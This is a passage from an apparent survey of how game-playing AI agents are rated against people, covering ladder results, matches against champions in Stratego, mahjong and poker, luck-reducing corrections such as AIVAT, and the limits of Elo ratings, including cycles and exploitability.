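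DeepNash played too few matches to establish its exact rank. It won 42 of 50, which gives a 95% interval for its true win rate of about 71% to 92%. On an Elo scale, that interval spans more than 250 points, while only 32 points separated DeepNash from second place, so it could have been the best player on the site or well outside the top three.

Perolat and colleagues concluded that DeepNash played at the level of a human expert, and the results support this. But ranking third on a website does not show that a program can beat the best players in the world. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues wrote that, despite this work, people had remained better at Stratego until their own program, Ataraxos, beat the game's most decorated player.

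Mahjong is harder to rate because four people play at once and luck affects every hand. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada et al., 2020) describes a Microsoft program that played 5,760 games of Japanese mahjong on Tenhou, a site with more than 350,000 active users. Tenhou's ranks rise through the *dan* levels to 10 dan. Players gain points for finishing first or second and lose points for finishing last, with a larger penalty at higher ranks.

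Suphx reached 10 dan, as more than 100 people had before it. But a player's "record rank" is the highest they have ever held, so it has the same weakness as a peak rating. For example, of two earlier programs, Bakuuchi had reached 9 dan and NAGA only 8, but Bakuuchi had played three times as many games, and their long-run results were almost identical.

Tenhou therefore also calculates a "stable rank", the level at which a player's gains and losses would balance. In units of 15 points, finishing last costs a player at D dan D + 2 units. In the room where Suphx played, the formula counts a first place as 5 units and a second place as 2. If $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_4$ are the numbers of first, second and last places, gains equal losses when

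$$5n_1 + 2n_2 = (D+2)\,n_4, \quad\text{so}\quad D = \frac{5n_1 + 2n_2}{n_4} - 2$$

Someone who finishes in each of the four places equally often has a stable rank of 5. Suphx's was 8.74:

| Player | Games | First place | Last place | Record rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 9 dan | 6.59 |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 8 dan | 6.64 |
| Top humans combined | 8,031 | 28.0% | 20.5% | 10 dan | 7.46 |
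| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 10 dan | 8.74 |

Suphx finished first only 1.3 percentage points more often than the top humans and last only 1.8 points less often, but these small differences were enough to put it more than a full dan ahead.

Measuring such small differences takes a huge number of games. With Suphx's results, the standard error of the stable rank after n games is about 29/√n dan, which is 2.9 dan after 100 games and 0.9 after 1,000. Li and colleagues say players usually need at least a few thousand games for a fairly reliable figure. After 5,760 games, Suphx's standard error was about 0.4 dan, and its lead over the top humans was about 2.7 standard errors. The lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, although its size is quite uncertain.

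Another weakness of the comparison with humans is that Suphx never faced a table of Tenhou's best players. It did very well against the people it was allowed to play, but the site didn't allow programs into its strongest room, which was open only to people of 7 dan or above. The best players spent most of their time there, and the scoring was different, so Li and colleagues could compare Suphx only with games that these people had occasionally played in the room below. No individual had played enough of those games, so the researchers pooled them and treated them as one player's. Experts may also not try as hard in a room they rarely visit.

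Other programs have since matched its record rank. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ have reached 10 dan, and LuckyJ has also beaten professional players.

### Clocks, and opponents who know

Ladder ratings measure how well someone plays under the site's time limits, which can help or hurt a program. In Generals.io, a turn lasts half a second. Straka and colleagues' agent chose a move in about 0.03 seconds and could act on every turn while its laptop stayed connected. A person has to look at the map, decide and press a key in the same half second, and will sometimes miss a turn or make a slip. Some of the agent's lead may come from speed, but the ladder results can't show how much. Testing the agent on a slower version of the game would help answer this.

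By contrast, the time limit hurt PokéChamp, an agent that uses a large language model to plan its moves in Pokémon. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (*PokéChamp*, 2025) ran it on Showdown's ladder for a week in September 2024. It lost about a third of its games by running out of time, won 76% of the others, and reached a rating just above 1300 after 50 games.

Karten and colleagues estimated that without the losses on time, the agent's rating would have been 1300 to 1500, in the top 10% to 30% of players. This is a reasonable guess about what a faster version might achieve, but the agent didn't earn that rating. It won only about half of all its games. The games it lost on time probably weren't typical, because long, difficult battles are more likely to use up the clock. When the researchers tested a faster version in March 2025, its rating stayed between 1150 and 1310. They suggest that popular strategies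 had changed since the language model was trained.

An agent can also get a higher rating if its opponents don't know what it is. PokéChamp struggled against opponents who kept switching their Pokémon, and people who knew they were playing it in live demonstrations noticed and exploited this weakness. Karten and colleagues concluded that agents should play anonymously for an accurate measurement. Anonymous play is right for measuring how an agent does against people who treat it like any other opponent, but it would be a poor guide to how the agent would do once people had studied it.

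Anonymous opponents on a large ladder have little opportunity to study an agent because most meet it only once or twice. Yu looked for signs that ladder players, who weren't told they were playing a program, adapted to it during a best-of-three set, and found none. Over all three runs, the agent won 53% of first games, 51% of second games and 62% of third games.

Yu then let people challenge the agent privately, knowing that it was an AI. After each game, the agent showed them how it had analysed every decision. Thirteen people played 83 matches, and the agent won 57. Against the most frequent challenger, it won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36. A drop of that size could easily be chance, and the agent's results against the second most frequent challenger improved slightly. The challengers were also volunteers with unknown ratings, so the results can't be converted into a rating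 for the agent.

StarCraft players could opt in to the possibility of meeting AlphaStar, a choice Yu's ladder opponents didn't have, but the site didn't tell them which opponent was AlphaStar. This arrangement is fairer to the players and keeps the agent anonymous during each game. But people who volunteer to play an AI may be stronger, keener or more experimental than those who don't.

These tests may become harder to run. Karten and colleagues ask other researchers to limit their use of the Showdown ladder so that people don't end up playing mostly against programs. Showdown introduced technical limits on ladder bots in April 2026, and its staff told Yu in August that they would probably revise the policy on bot accounts. If more sites keep programs out of some rooms, as Tenhou does, researchers will have to find other ways to test programs against the strongest human players.

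## Set matches against experts and corrections for luck

Sites such as Tenhou keep programs away from their strongest players, but a researcher can invite one of those players to a match. The opponent's strength is then well known, and the two sides can agree on the number of games before they start. However, few champions will play more than a few dozen games, so luck can strongly affect the result. To reduce this problem, poker researchers have used very long matches and statistical corrections that remove part of the luck.

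### Twenty games against a champion

Sokota and colleagues arranged a 20-game series between their Stratego agent, Ataraxos, and Pim Niemeijer. Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national titles, and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. With each draw counted as half a win, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 301 Elo points.

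Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. One win and four draws earned Niemeijer an extra $300 out of a possible $2,000. Payments like these matter because an expert who treats a match as an exhibition may try risky or amusing ideas.

If both sides had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Ataraxos would have had less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning at least 15 of 16. The series therefore leaves little doubt that Ataraxos was stronger, but the size of its lead is much less certain. A rough 95% interval runs from about 170 points to more than 600.

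Obscuro's 16–4 win at Fog of War chess also leaves its rating lead over its opponent uncertain, with an interval of roughly 45 to 485 points. Even 100 games with the same 80% score would leave a range of about 154 to 335. The opponent's rating of 2318 adds more uncertainty. The opponent was at the top of the rating list, and players in that position have usually had some good luck, so 2318 may be a little too high.

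Before that match, Obscuro played 117 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* excludes 17, for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who clearly lost on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. If its opponents' ratings averaged about 1730, the middle of the range, Elo's formula predicts that a player rated 2318 would also win 97%. These games therefore show that Obscuro was much stronger than ordinary players, but only the 20-game match shows that it was stronger than the best player.

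Sokota and colleagues' agent for Barrage, the shorter and more random version of Stratego, played more games. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The researchers report a p-value below 0.000013 for the combined record. If there were no draws, that p-value corresponds to about 130 wins in 200 games, or a lead of 108 Elo points. The margin is much smaller than in the 20 games against Niemeijer, but the evidence that the agent was better is stronger.

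### A person who learns and a program that doesn't

Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could try an unusual setup and use it again if it worked. The games were spread over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between them. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program.

The 85% score is therefore probably a cautious estimate of how Ataraxos would do against an equally good player meeting it for the first time. It could still be too high an estimate for games against someone who had studied the program for a year. Obscuro's opponent had even less time to learn, playing ten games on each of two days with one night to analyse the first ten.

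Learning also makes the usual margins of error unreliable, because they assume that every game has the same win probability. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of winning each game in the first half of a 20-game match, but only 50% in the second half because its opponent has found a weakness. It will win about 14 games, and that 70% score won't match its win probability in either half. Comparing the two halves may not reveal the change, because the difference between two sets of ten games has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

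People can also get worse during a match because they are tired or discouraged. Sokota and colleagues spread out their games partly to prevent fatigue. A fixed schedule with rest days makes a decline in the agent's results easier to interpret, but distinguishing the human player's learning from a run of luck takes far more than 20 games.

### Counting chips instead of wins

The number of hands a poker player wins is a poor measure of skill, even over thousands of hands. Suppose a player wins one big blind in 60% of hands and loses two big blinds in the other 40%. An Elo rating based on individual hands would put this player 70 points ahead of their opponent, although they lose an average of 0.2 big blinds per hand.

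Poker researchers instead report the average amount won per hand, which for this player is −200 mbb/h. Provost and colleagues put the win rate of strong professionals at around 50 mbb/h.

In January 2017, four professional specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, report that it won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h) and beat each of the four individually. Spice's announcement, *Upping the Ante*, gave the number of hands in advance, so nobody could stop the match when Libratus was having a good run.

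Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the program's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. Over 120,000 hands with a big blind of $100, that is 147 mbb/h, so the published margin matches the plain chip count. Brown and Sandholm's p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h. Even with that many hands, the 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 225 mbb/h, so its upper end is about three times its lower end.

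In a shorter match two years earlier, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 90 mbb/h over 80,000 hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes that result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

Someone could still rate poker players with Elo by counting who finishes ahead after a fixed number of hands. But the rating gap would depend heavily on the number chosen. The table assumes an average win of 147 mbb/h and a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, which is what Libratus's standard error implies:

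| Hands per match | Chance that the better player finishes ahead | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 92 |
| 10,000 | 85% | 306 |

The same two players have the same mbb/h in every row. This makes mbb/h easier to compare between studies, as long as the opponents are similar and the players start each hand with similar numbers of chips.

Unlike Ataraxos, Libratus changed during its match. Each night, its software chose up to three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its strategy handled imprecisely, and calculated better responses to them. A weakness that a professional found one day could therefore be gone the next. Its result of 147 mbb/h includes the effect of these updates, and a copy without them might have done worse.

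The professionals had a reason to keep trying after they fell behind. Each was guaranteed $20,000 of the $200,000 prize pool, and each player's share of the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better they did than the worst of the four.

### The same cards twice

Organisers often use duplicate deals in matches between programs, but these are harder to arrange for people, because someone who played the same deal twice would remember the cards. Instead, a teammate has to play the swapped version in another room, and the organisers add the two people's results.

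The saving depends on how closely the two results offset each other. Let σ be the standard deviation of one hand and −ρ the correlation between the agent's results in the two versions. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{2}$$

The average result of two unrelated hands would have a variance of σ²/2. Duplicate deals therefore halve the number of hands needed if ρ is 0.5, but don't reduce it if ρ is zero. The more the two versions of a hand diverge, the smaller ρ becomes.

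*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) used a version of this idea that needs no teammate to evaluate Pluribus, a program that plays six-player hold'em. In one experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The researchers replayed every hand with another copy, called the Control, in the professional's seat, and subtracted the Control's result from the professional's.

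If a professional loses three big blinds with a pair of kings and the Control loses two and a half with the same cards, the professional scores −0.5 for the hand. Subtracting the Control's results doesn't favour either side, because six copies of the same program break even on average. This method works only when every other player at the table is a program that can replay the hand.

### A correction that averages zero

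Researchers can also remove some of the luck from a single hand's result without replaying the hand. For each random event, they estimate how much more or less it was worth than the average of all the events that could have happened, then subtract that difference from the result.

For example, in a game with two cards, the agent receives the high or low card with equal probability. It wins 4 chips on average with the high card and loses 2 with the low card, so its true average is +1. The researchers don't know these figures, but they estimate that the high card is worth +3 and the low card −1. The average of their estimates is +1, so they count the high card as 2 chips of good luck and the low card as 2 chips of bad luck. They subtract 2 from the result after a high card and add 2 after a low one.

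The corrections cancel on average, whatever the estimates are. But good estimates reduce the variation and bad ones increase it. The last column shows what happens if the agent is lucky enough to get 60 high cards in 100 hands:

| Estimated worth of high and low card | Result with high card | Result with low card | True average | Average with 60 high cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +4 | −2 | +1 | +1.6 |
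| +3 and −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1.2 |
| +4 and −2 (exactly right) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| −2 and +4 (backwards) | +7 | −5 | +1 | +2.2 |

Statisticians call this method control variates. Kim and Sandholm (2026) give its general form in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. If the correction has a correlation of ρ with the uncorrected results and researchers scale it optimally, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A single correction would need a correlation of about 0.94 to cut the standard deviation to a third of its original value.

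A control variate leaves the average result unchanged even if the researchers judge hands poorly, as long as they know the probabilities of the deal. Edelkamp's Skat correction, which divides the game value by hand strength, does not guarantee this.

### What AIVAT adds

Early methods of this kind corrected only for chance events, not for a program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. DIVAT (2006) took its estimates from a strategy for all the players, and MIVAT (2009) allowed any estimates. Burch and colleagues extended the method with AIVAT, which also uses the program's strategy to correct for its random choices.

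Suppose a program bets a quarter of the time with a certain hand and checks otherwise. If the researchers estimate that betting is worth 2 chips and checking is worth 0, the program's average is 0.5 chips. They subtract 1.5 chips from its result when it bets and add 0.5 when it checks. These corrections also average zero, and they remove some of the luck of bluffing at the right moment.

AIVAT also evaluates hands that the program could have held but didn't. The opponent can't see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way if those cards had been different. For example, in a three-card game, the opponent might have a king and call a bet. The program always bets with an ace and half the time with a queen. It wins 2 chips with the ace and loses 2 with the queen.

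Seeing the bet makes the ace twice as likely as the queen. AIVAT therefore records a result of 2 × ⅔ − 2 × ⅓, or about +0.67, regardless of which card the program actually had. In general, if $p_h$ is the probability that the program would receive hand h and then play as it did, and $v_h$ is the result with that hand, this part of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_h p_h v_h}{\sum_h p_h}$$

An earlier technique, imaginary observations, already used this kind of average. AIVAT combines it with the corrections for cards and for the program's choices. Burch and colleagues tested each method on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between two copies of the same program. The big blind was 2 chips:

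| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about three, and so the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. The uncorrected standard deviation, 13 big blinds per hand, is close to the 14 implied by the Libratus match. An experiment designed to detect an edge of 50 mbb/h would need about 530,000 hands without AIVAT and about 51,000 with it.

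How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on the quality of the estimates. In Leduc, a small poker game, Burch and colleagues used estimates that were nearly perfect for two copies of the same program playing each other, and AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using only one copy's strategy. When they replaced the other copy with a program that called or raised at random, AIVAT removed 75%. Adding the random program's strategy to the calculation lowered the reduction to 69%, because the estimates assumed a much better opponent.

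In a match against people, researchers know the program's strategy but not the humans'. AIVAT can therefore correct for the cards and the program's bluffs, but not for a human who happens to bluff at the right time. It also requires the program's probability of choosing each action, including with hands it didn't hold, so an outsider with only the hand histories can't reproduce the calculation.

Provost and colleagues correct for luck by building AIVAT into their poker benchmark. The strongest language model in their March 2026 results, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/h over 5,000 hands, with a reported error of 30 mbb/h. If the standard deviation is 13 big blinds per hand, the error without a correction would be around 180 mbb/h, which is larger than the loss.

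### Pluribus before and after the correction

The main Pluribus experiment seated one copy of the program with five professionals from a pool of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus finished behind in chips. Kim and Sandholm give its result as −70 mbb/h, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, it was ahead by 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25.

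The two figures are compatible, because the chip count alone is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about −240 to +100. Reducing the standard error from 88 to 25 improves precision as much as playing 12 times as many hands would, and the more precise estimate falls on the other side of zero.

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which tested only whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-sided 95% interval runs from −1 to +97, so the result would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. But in the other experiment, with one professional and five copies of Pluribus, Pluribus was ahead by 32.7 mbb/h with a standard error of 14.9. Combining the two one-tailed tests gives a break-even program about a 0.2% chance of doing so well.

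The professionals accidentally played 13 extra hands in the main experiment, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Including them would have raised Pluribus's result from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/h. The change is small, but 13 hands are only about 0.13% of the match.

The professionals also had a good chance to learn their opponents' habits, because they could identify Pluribus and each human kept the same alias throughout. Brown (2019) takes the program's steady results as a sign that the professionals didn't find a weakness to exploit. But the daily results were so noisy that a small improvement in the professionals' play might not have been visible.

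Brown and Sandholm paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, based on their results after a correction for luck. A professional who got bad cards therefore had less reason to gamble in order to catch up. The corrections for individual professionals were cruder than the one for Pluribus because the researchers didn't know the humans' strategies. They couldn't reliably identify any of the 13 as a winner or loser against that table.

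### Choosing the estimates after the match

Corrections are guaranteed to average zero only if researchers choose their estimates without looking at the results. In the two-card game, where the true average is +1 chip per hand, someone who knows that 60 of the 100 cards were high can choose estimates that produce any corrected average they like. Estimating the cards at +20 and −20 gives −2.4 chips per hand, and swapping the estimates gives +5.6.

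In this simple game, the individual results would vary so much that nobody would trust the average. Real poker has far more situations, and a computer can shift the average and reduce the variation at the same time by adjusting a separate estimate for each one.

Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this with the published hands from the main Pluribus experiment. When they adjusted the estimates to make each player's results vary as little as possible, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, mostly with standard errors below 100. They cannot all have won, because every chip one player wins comes from another.

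Then they adjusted the estimates separately for each player, once to make the player look like a winner and once to make them look like a loser. Both attempts succeeded for all 14 players, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. A researcher who wanted to show that an agent was superhuman could do the same, perhaps without realising it, by trying several sets of estimates and keeping the one with the smallest error.

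Kim and Sandholm conclude that researchers must finalize the estimates before they see the match data. They don't know of any earlier study that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus results were correct. Values calculated before the match from a program's games against itself are a safe choice. Publishing the values or a digital fingerprint of the file in advance would let others check that nobody changed them.

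Researchers without such values can learn estimates from some of the hands and apply them to others. Kim and Sandholm did this in the second part of their study, dividing the Pluribus hands into ten groups and correcting each group with estimates learned from the other nine. They also calculated how uncertain each corrected result was and gave less weight to the uncertain ones:

| Method | Win rate (mbb/h) | Standard error |
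|---|---|---|
| Chip count | −70 | 88 |
| Learned estimates, equal weights | −25 | 99 |
| Learned estimates, weighted by certainty | −22 | 75 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's own strategy | +48 | 25 |

The weighting reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, which Kim and Sandholm calculate as needing 43% fewer hands. But their unweighted method was less precise than counting chips, and the saving compared with the chip count is about 27%. AIVAT with access to the program's strategy is still far more precise than any of these methods.

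Weighting can also introduce bias. If the least certain hands tend to be those with the biggest pots, a player who wins many small pots and loses a few big ones will look better than they should. Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias in their result at about 3 mbb/h, far less than the reduction in the standard error, and argue that in theory the model they used should produce none. They also doubt that a player could exploit the weighting, since the player would have to predict which positions will have uncertain estimates.

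### Putting a corrected result into an Elo update

Elo's update compares the actual score S with the expected score. A site could replace S with a score corrected for luck, using estimates of the chance of winning in place of chips. Suppose two equally rated players get a deal that gives one of them a 90% chance of winning. The deal was worth 0.4 more than average to that player, so the site subtracts 0.4 from that player's score and adds 0.4 to the opponent's. With K = 20, the changes would be:

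| Chance of winning with the deal | Result | Corrected score | Normal rating change | Corrected rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Win | 0.6 | +10 | +2 |
| 90% | Loss | −0.4 | −10 | −18 |
| 10% | Win | 1.4 | +10 | +18 |
| 10% | Loss | 0.4 | −10 | −2 |

The corrected score can be below 0 or above 1, but the update formula still works. If every deal were this lopsided, the correction would reduce the standard deviation of a single score from 0.5 to 0.3. The noise in a settled rating would fall in the same proportion, from 42 points to 25, without making the rating slower to respond.

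The ratings would still settle at the same levels, because the corrections average zero and each player's average corrected score therefore equals their actual win rate. Ratings in a luck-heavy game would stay bunched together, and if a coin flip decided half the games, the measured gap still could not exceed 191 points. The rummy formula of Chakraborty and colleagues instead changes the expected score, which can push ratings away from the right level if its hand adjustment is wrong.

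The benefit would be greatest for a frozen agent, whose developers can supply its strategy. For two humans, a site could correct only for chance, as MIVAT does. In the no-limit hold'em test, MIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by about a third, compared with 90% for AIVAT. People might also dislike the results. A player with an expected score of 0.76 would lose about 3 rating points after winning with the 90% deal, and nobody could check the change without the site's estimates.

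Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that AIVAT can evaluate any game, so the same approach could work outside poker. Stratego has no deals to correct for, but Ataraxos chooses its setups at random from known probabilities, and it already has a neural network that estimates its chance of winning. Researchers could use those probabilities and estimates to remove some of the luck of its hidden setup. They couldn't remove the luck in Niemeijer's choices, and they would have to sample Ataraxos's possible setups, because there are far too many to average over them all.

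A simpler option is to correct the chip count for luck over a whole poker match and award the win to whoever is ahead after the correction. This changes what the rating measures, because the better player finishes ahead more often when there is less luck, as in a longer match. In 1,000-hand matches with a true edge of 147 mbb/h, cutting the standard deviation to a third would raise the better player's win rate from 63% to 84%, and the Elo gap from 92 points to about 290. An agent rated this way would look much stronger than an identical agent rated by its actual wins, so the two kinds of result can't be combined in one rating list.

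## What one rating number cannot show about an agent's strength

Correcting for luck makes a rating more precise, but it is still a single number. It can't show that an agent does well against one style of play and badly against another, or how the agent would do against someone who had found its weaknesses.

### Agents that beat each other in a circle

Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. If they meet equally often, each wins half its games, so all three get the same Elo rating. The formula then predicts a 50% score in every pairing, but each program actually scores 100% against one opponent and 0% against the other. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues conclude in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo has no predictive power in a game like this.

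They also give a less extreme case from Go. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against a version that used a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version won every game against Zen, another Go program. But Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

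Ratings can fit every pairing exactly only if the rating gaps around every loop of three players add up to zero. In the loop that Angliss and colleagues found among their Pokémon agents, the gaps add up to about 636 points. FP's 83% score against BCFP corresponds to a lead of 275 points, BCFP had the same lead over DO, and DO's 62% score against FP corresponds to a lead of 85 points. Even if DO's win over FP was luck and the two are really equal, the total would be 551.

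Balduzzi and colleagues propose a multidimensional Elo rating that gives each player extra numbers to describe their style. In the simplest version, player i has a rating $R_i$ and two style numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$. On the usual Elo scale, the prediction is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j)/400}}$$

Each player's style numbers give a point on a map. The correction for a pair of players is zero when their points lie in the same direction from the centre. Corrections can also form a cycle, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A.

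For the three Pokémon agents, the 636 points split equally into a 212-point style advantage in each pairing. In ordinary ratings, FP is then 64 points above BCFP, and BCFP is 64 above DO. Against BCFP, FP's 64-point lead plus its 212-point style advantage gives the observed 83% win rate. Against DO, FP has a 127-point lead but a 212-point style disadvantage, so DO is the favourite by 85 points.

A model with nine adjustable numbers can easily fit three results exactly. A better test is whether the extra numbers help predict results that researchers left out of the fit.

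### Ordered games whose gaps don't add up

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can misrank players even without cycles. In many real games, the players have a clear order, but the gaps between them aren't additive, so the gap between A and C may not equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Elo assumes that it does, and can therefore get the order wrong.

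Suppose player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 55% of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. Player 1 is the favourite against both opponents, but if all three meet equally often, player 2 has the best average score, 70% to player 1's 55%. Elo ratings fitted to these results put player 2 about 77 points above player 1, which implies that player 2 wins 61% of the games between them, although the real figure is 45%.

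An AI agent that plays safely and wins narrowly against everyone could have a lower rating than an agent that beats weak opponents decisively, even if the safer agent wins most of the games between them.

Bertrand and colleagues' alternative gives each player a strength u and a consistency v. On a natural log-odds scale, the chance that i beats j is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)}}$$

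A consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In poker, someone who often bets everything before seeing the shared cards would probably have low consistency (a low v), because that style brings the odds closer to even against both weak and strong opponents.

The researchers hid 20% of the pairings in many tables of results and tried to predict the hidden results. Their method improved on Elo most in games they considered cyclic, such as Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and Blotto, in which players secretly divide troops between battlefields. Both games have hidden information. But the tables for these games compare computer strategies, and people may not use such a wide range of strategies.

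The human data came from 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games. Chess was fully ordered when the analysis included only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. StarCraft looked less ordered even with a minimum of 200. Few pairs play each other that often, so the results are weak evidence about a typical ladder game, but they suggest that cycles are a bigger concern in StarCraft, which has fog of war.

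### When some opponents appear too often

The choice of opponents can also change the order of a rating list. Suppose program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. With one copy of each program, all three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B another opponent it nearly always beats and A another it nearly always loses to. In a round robin, Elo then rates B about 179 points above A, even though A wins 99% of their games.

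Multidimensional Elo doesn't solve this, since adding copies of agents can manipulate it too, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

A poor choice of who plays whom can distort ratings even more. In an example from *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, five players have a strict order of strength. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, and either would beat player 5 in 99%. Player 3 plays only player 5, so it gets a rating about 800 points above player 5's. Player 2 never plays player 5, but it beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%. Those results put player 2 only about 155 points above player 5, and so far below player 3, even though player 2 is stronger.

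Player 3 therefore ends up rated about 644 points above player 2, who is stronger. More games on the same schedule wouldn't correct this, and the margins of error don't reveal it. After 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for the two ratings were far apart and in the wrong order. The example is invented and extreme, but the same error can occur when an agent's only link to human ratings is a chain of other programs.

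Repeated tasks have a similar effect. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, using one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After they had added 250, it had dropped from first place to well down the Elo ranking, although its answers had not changed. Its original first place is weak evidence of its strength because it was judging itself, but its fall shows how much the ranking depends on the mix of prompts. In a game, the equivalent is testing an agent on too many similar maps or Pokémon teams.

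Balduzzi and colleagues address repetition with Nash averaging. In this method, two imaginary managers each choose an agent, or a random mixture of agents, to play against the other's choice. At equilibrium, neither can do better by choosing differently. Each agent is rated by its results against the equilibrium mixture. In the example with two copies of C, the mixture is one-third A, one-third B and one-sixth each of the two copies of C. All the agents tie, as they did before C was duplicated.

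Liu and colleagues extend this idea to a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first in their ratings even with 500 added prompts. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes another method that ignores copies.

Ignoring copies has drawbacks. Nash averaging can end up evaluating agents on just a few tasks even when data is plentiful, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out, and it gives researchers no way to give important tasks more weight. The equilibrium mixture can also change sharply when the results change slightly.

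On a public ladder, a rating should reflect how many people use each style. If half the players attack early, an agent that defends well against early attacks will win more games there and should be rated higher. Repeated styles bias a rating when the repetition comes from the test's design, and they mislead readers who take the rating as a measure of play against a different set of opponents.

### Winning more and being harder to beat

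An agent can raise its rating by exploiting other players' habits, which may leave it with bad habits of its own. Suppose the people on a rock-paper-scissors site play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays paper wins half its games against them and draws a quarter, so it averages 0.625 points per game if a draw counts as half a win. An agent that plays each move at random a third of the time averages 0.5 against anyone.

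| Agent's strategy | Score against these people | Rating lead over them | Worst average score against any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.625 | 89 | 0 |
| Paper half the time, balanced otherwise | 0.5625 | 44 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent that always plays paper has a rating 89 points above the balanced agent's, but anyone who always plays scissors beats it every game. The two agents score 50% each against each other, although Elo predicts 62.5% for the paper player. The paper player's lead over people disappears if they switch one move in eight from rock to scissors, and people do learn from playing against a frozen agent.

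Balanced play works better in real card games than in rock-paper-scissors, where every move does equally well against a balanced opponent, so people can't make mistakes against one. Poker players can make mistakes, such as folding hands they should play, and a balanced agent profits from these mistakes without adapting. A balanced poker program can therefore earn a high rating, although a program that targets its opponents' habits might earn a higher one.

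### How exploitability works

Exploitability is an agent's average loss to its worst possible opponent. Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, use a standard formula for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

$$\text{exploitability} = \max_{s} W_1(s, a_2) + \max_{s} W_2(a_1, s)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agent's strategies in seats 1 and 2, s is any strategy an opponent could use, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the average winnings of the player in each seat. The first term is the most an opponent could win from seat 1 while the agent plays seat 2, and the second is the same with the seats swapped. Adding the two cancels any built-in advantage of one seat. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, always playing paper has an exploitability of 2 and balanced play has an exploitability of 0.

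The best-suited opponent knows how the agent plays but can't see its cards. To find this opponent, a computer works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, it uses the agent's strategy and earlier moves to work out how likely each hidden hand is, then picks the action with the highest average result for the opponent.

This measure suits two-player games with hidden information because a good player has to vary their choices. A pattern in those choices may do no harm for thousands of games, and so not affect the rating, until somebody notices it. These games also have an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat on average once seat advantages cancel out, so zero is a meaningful target.

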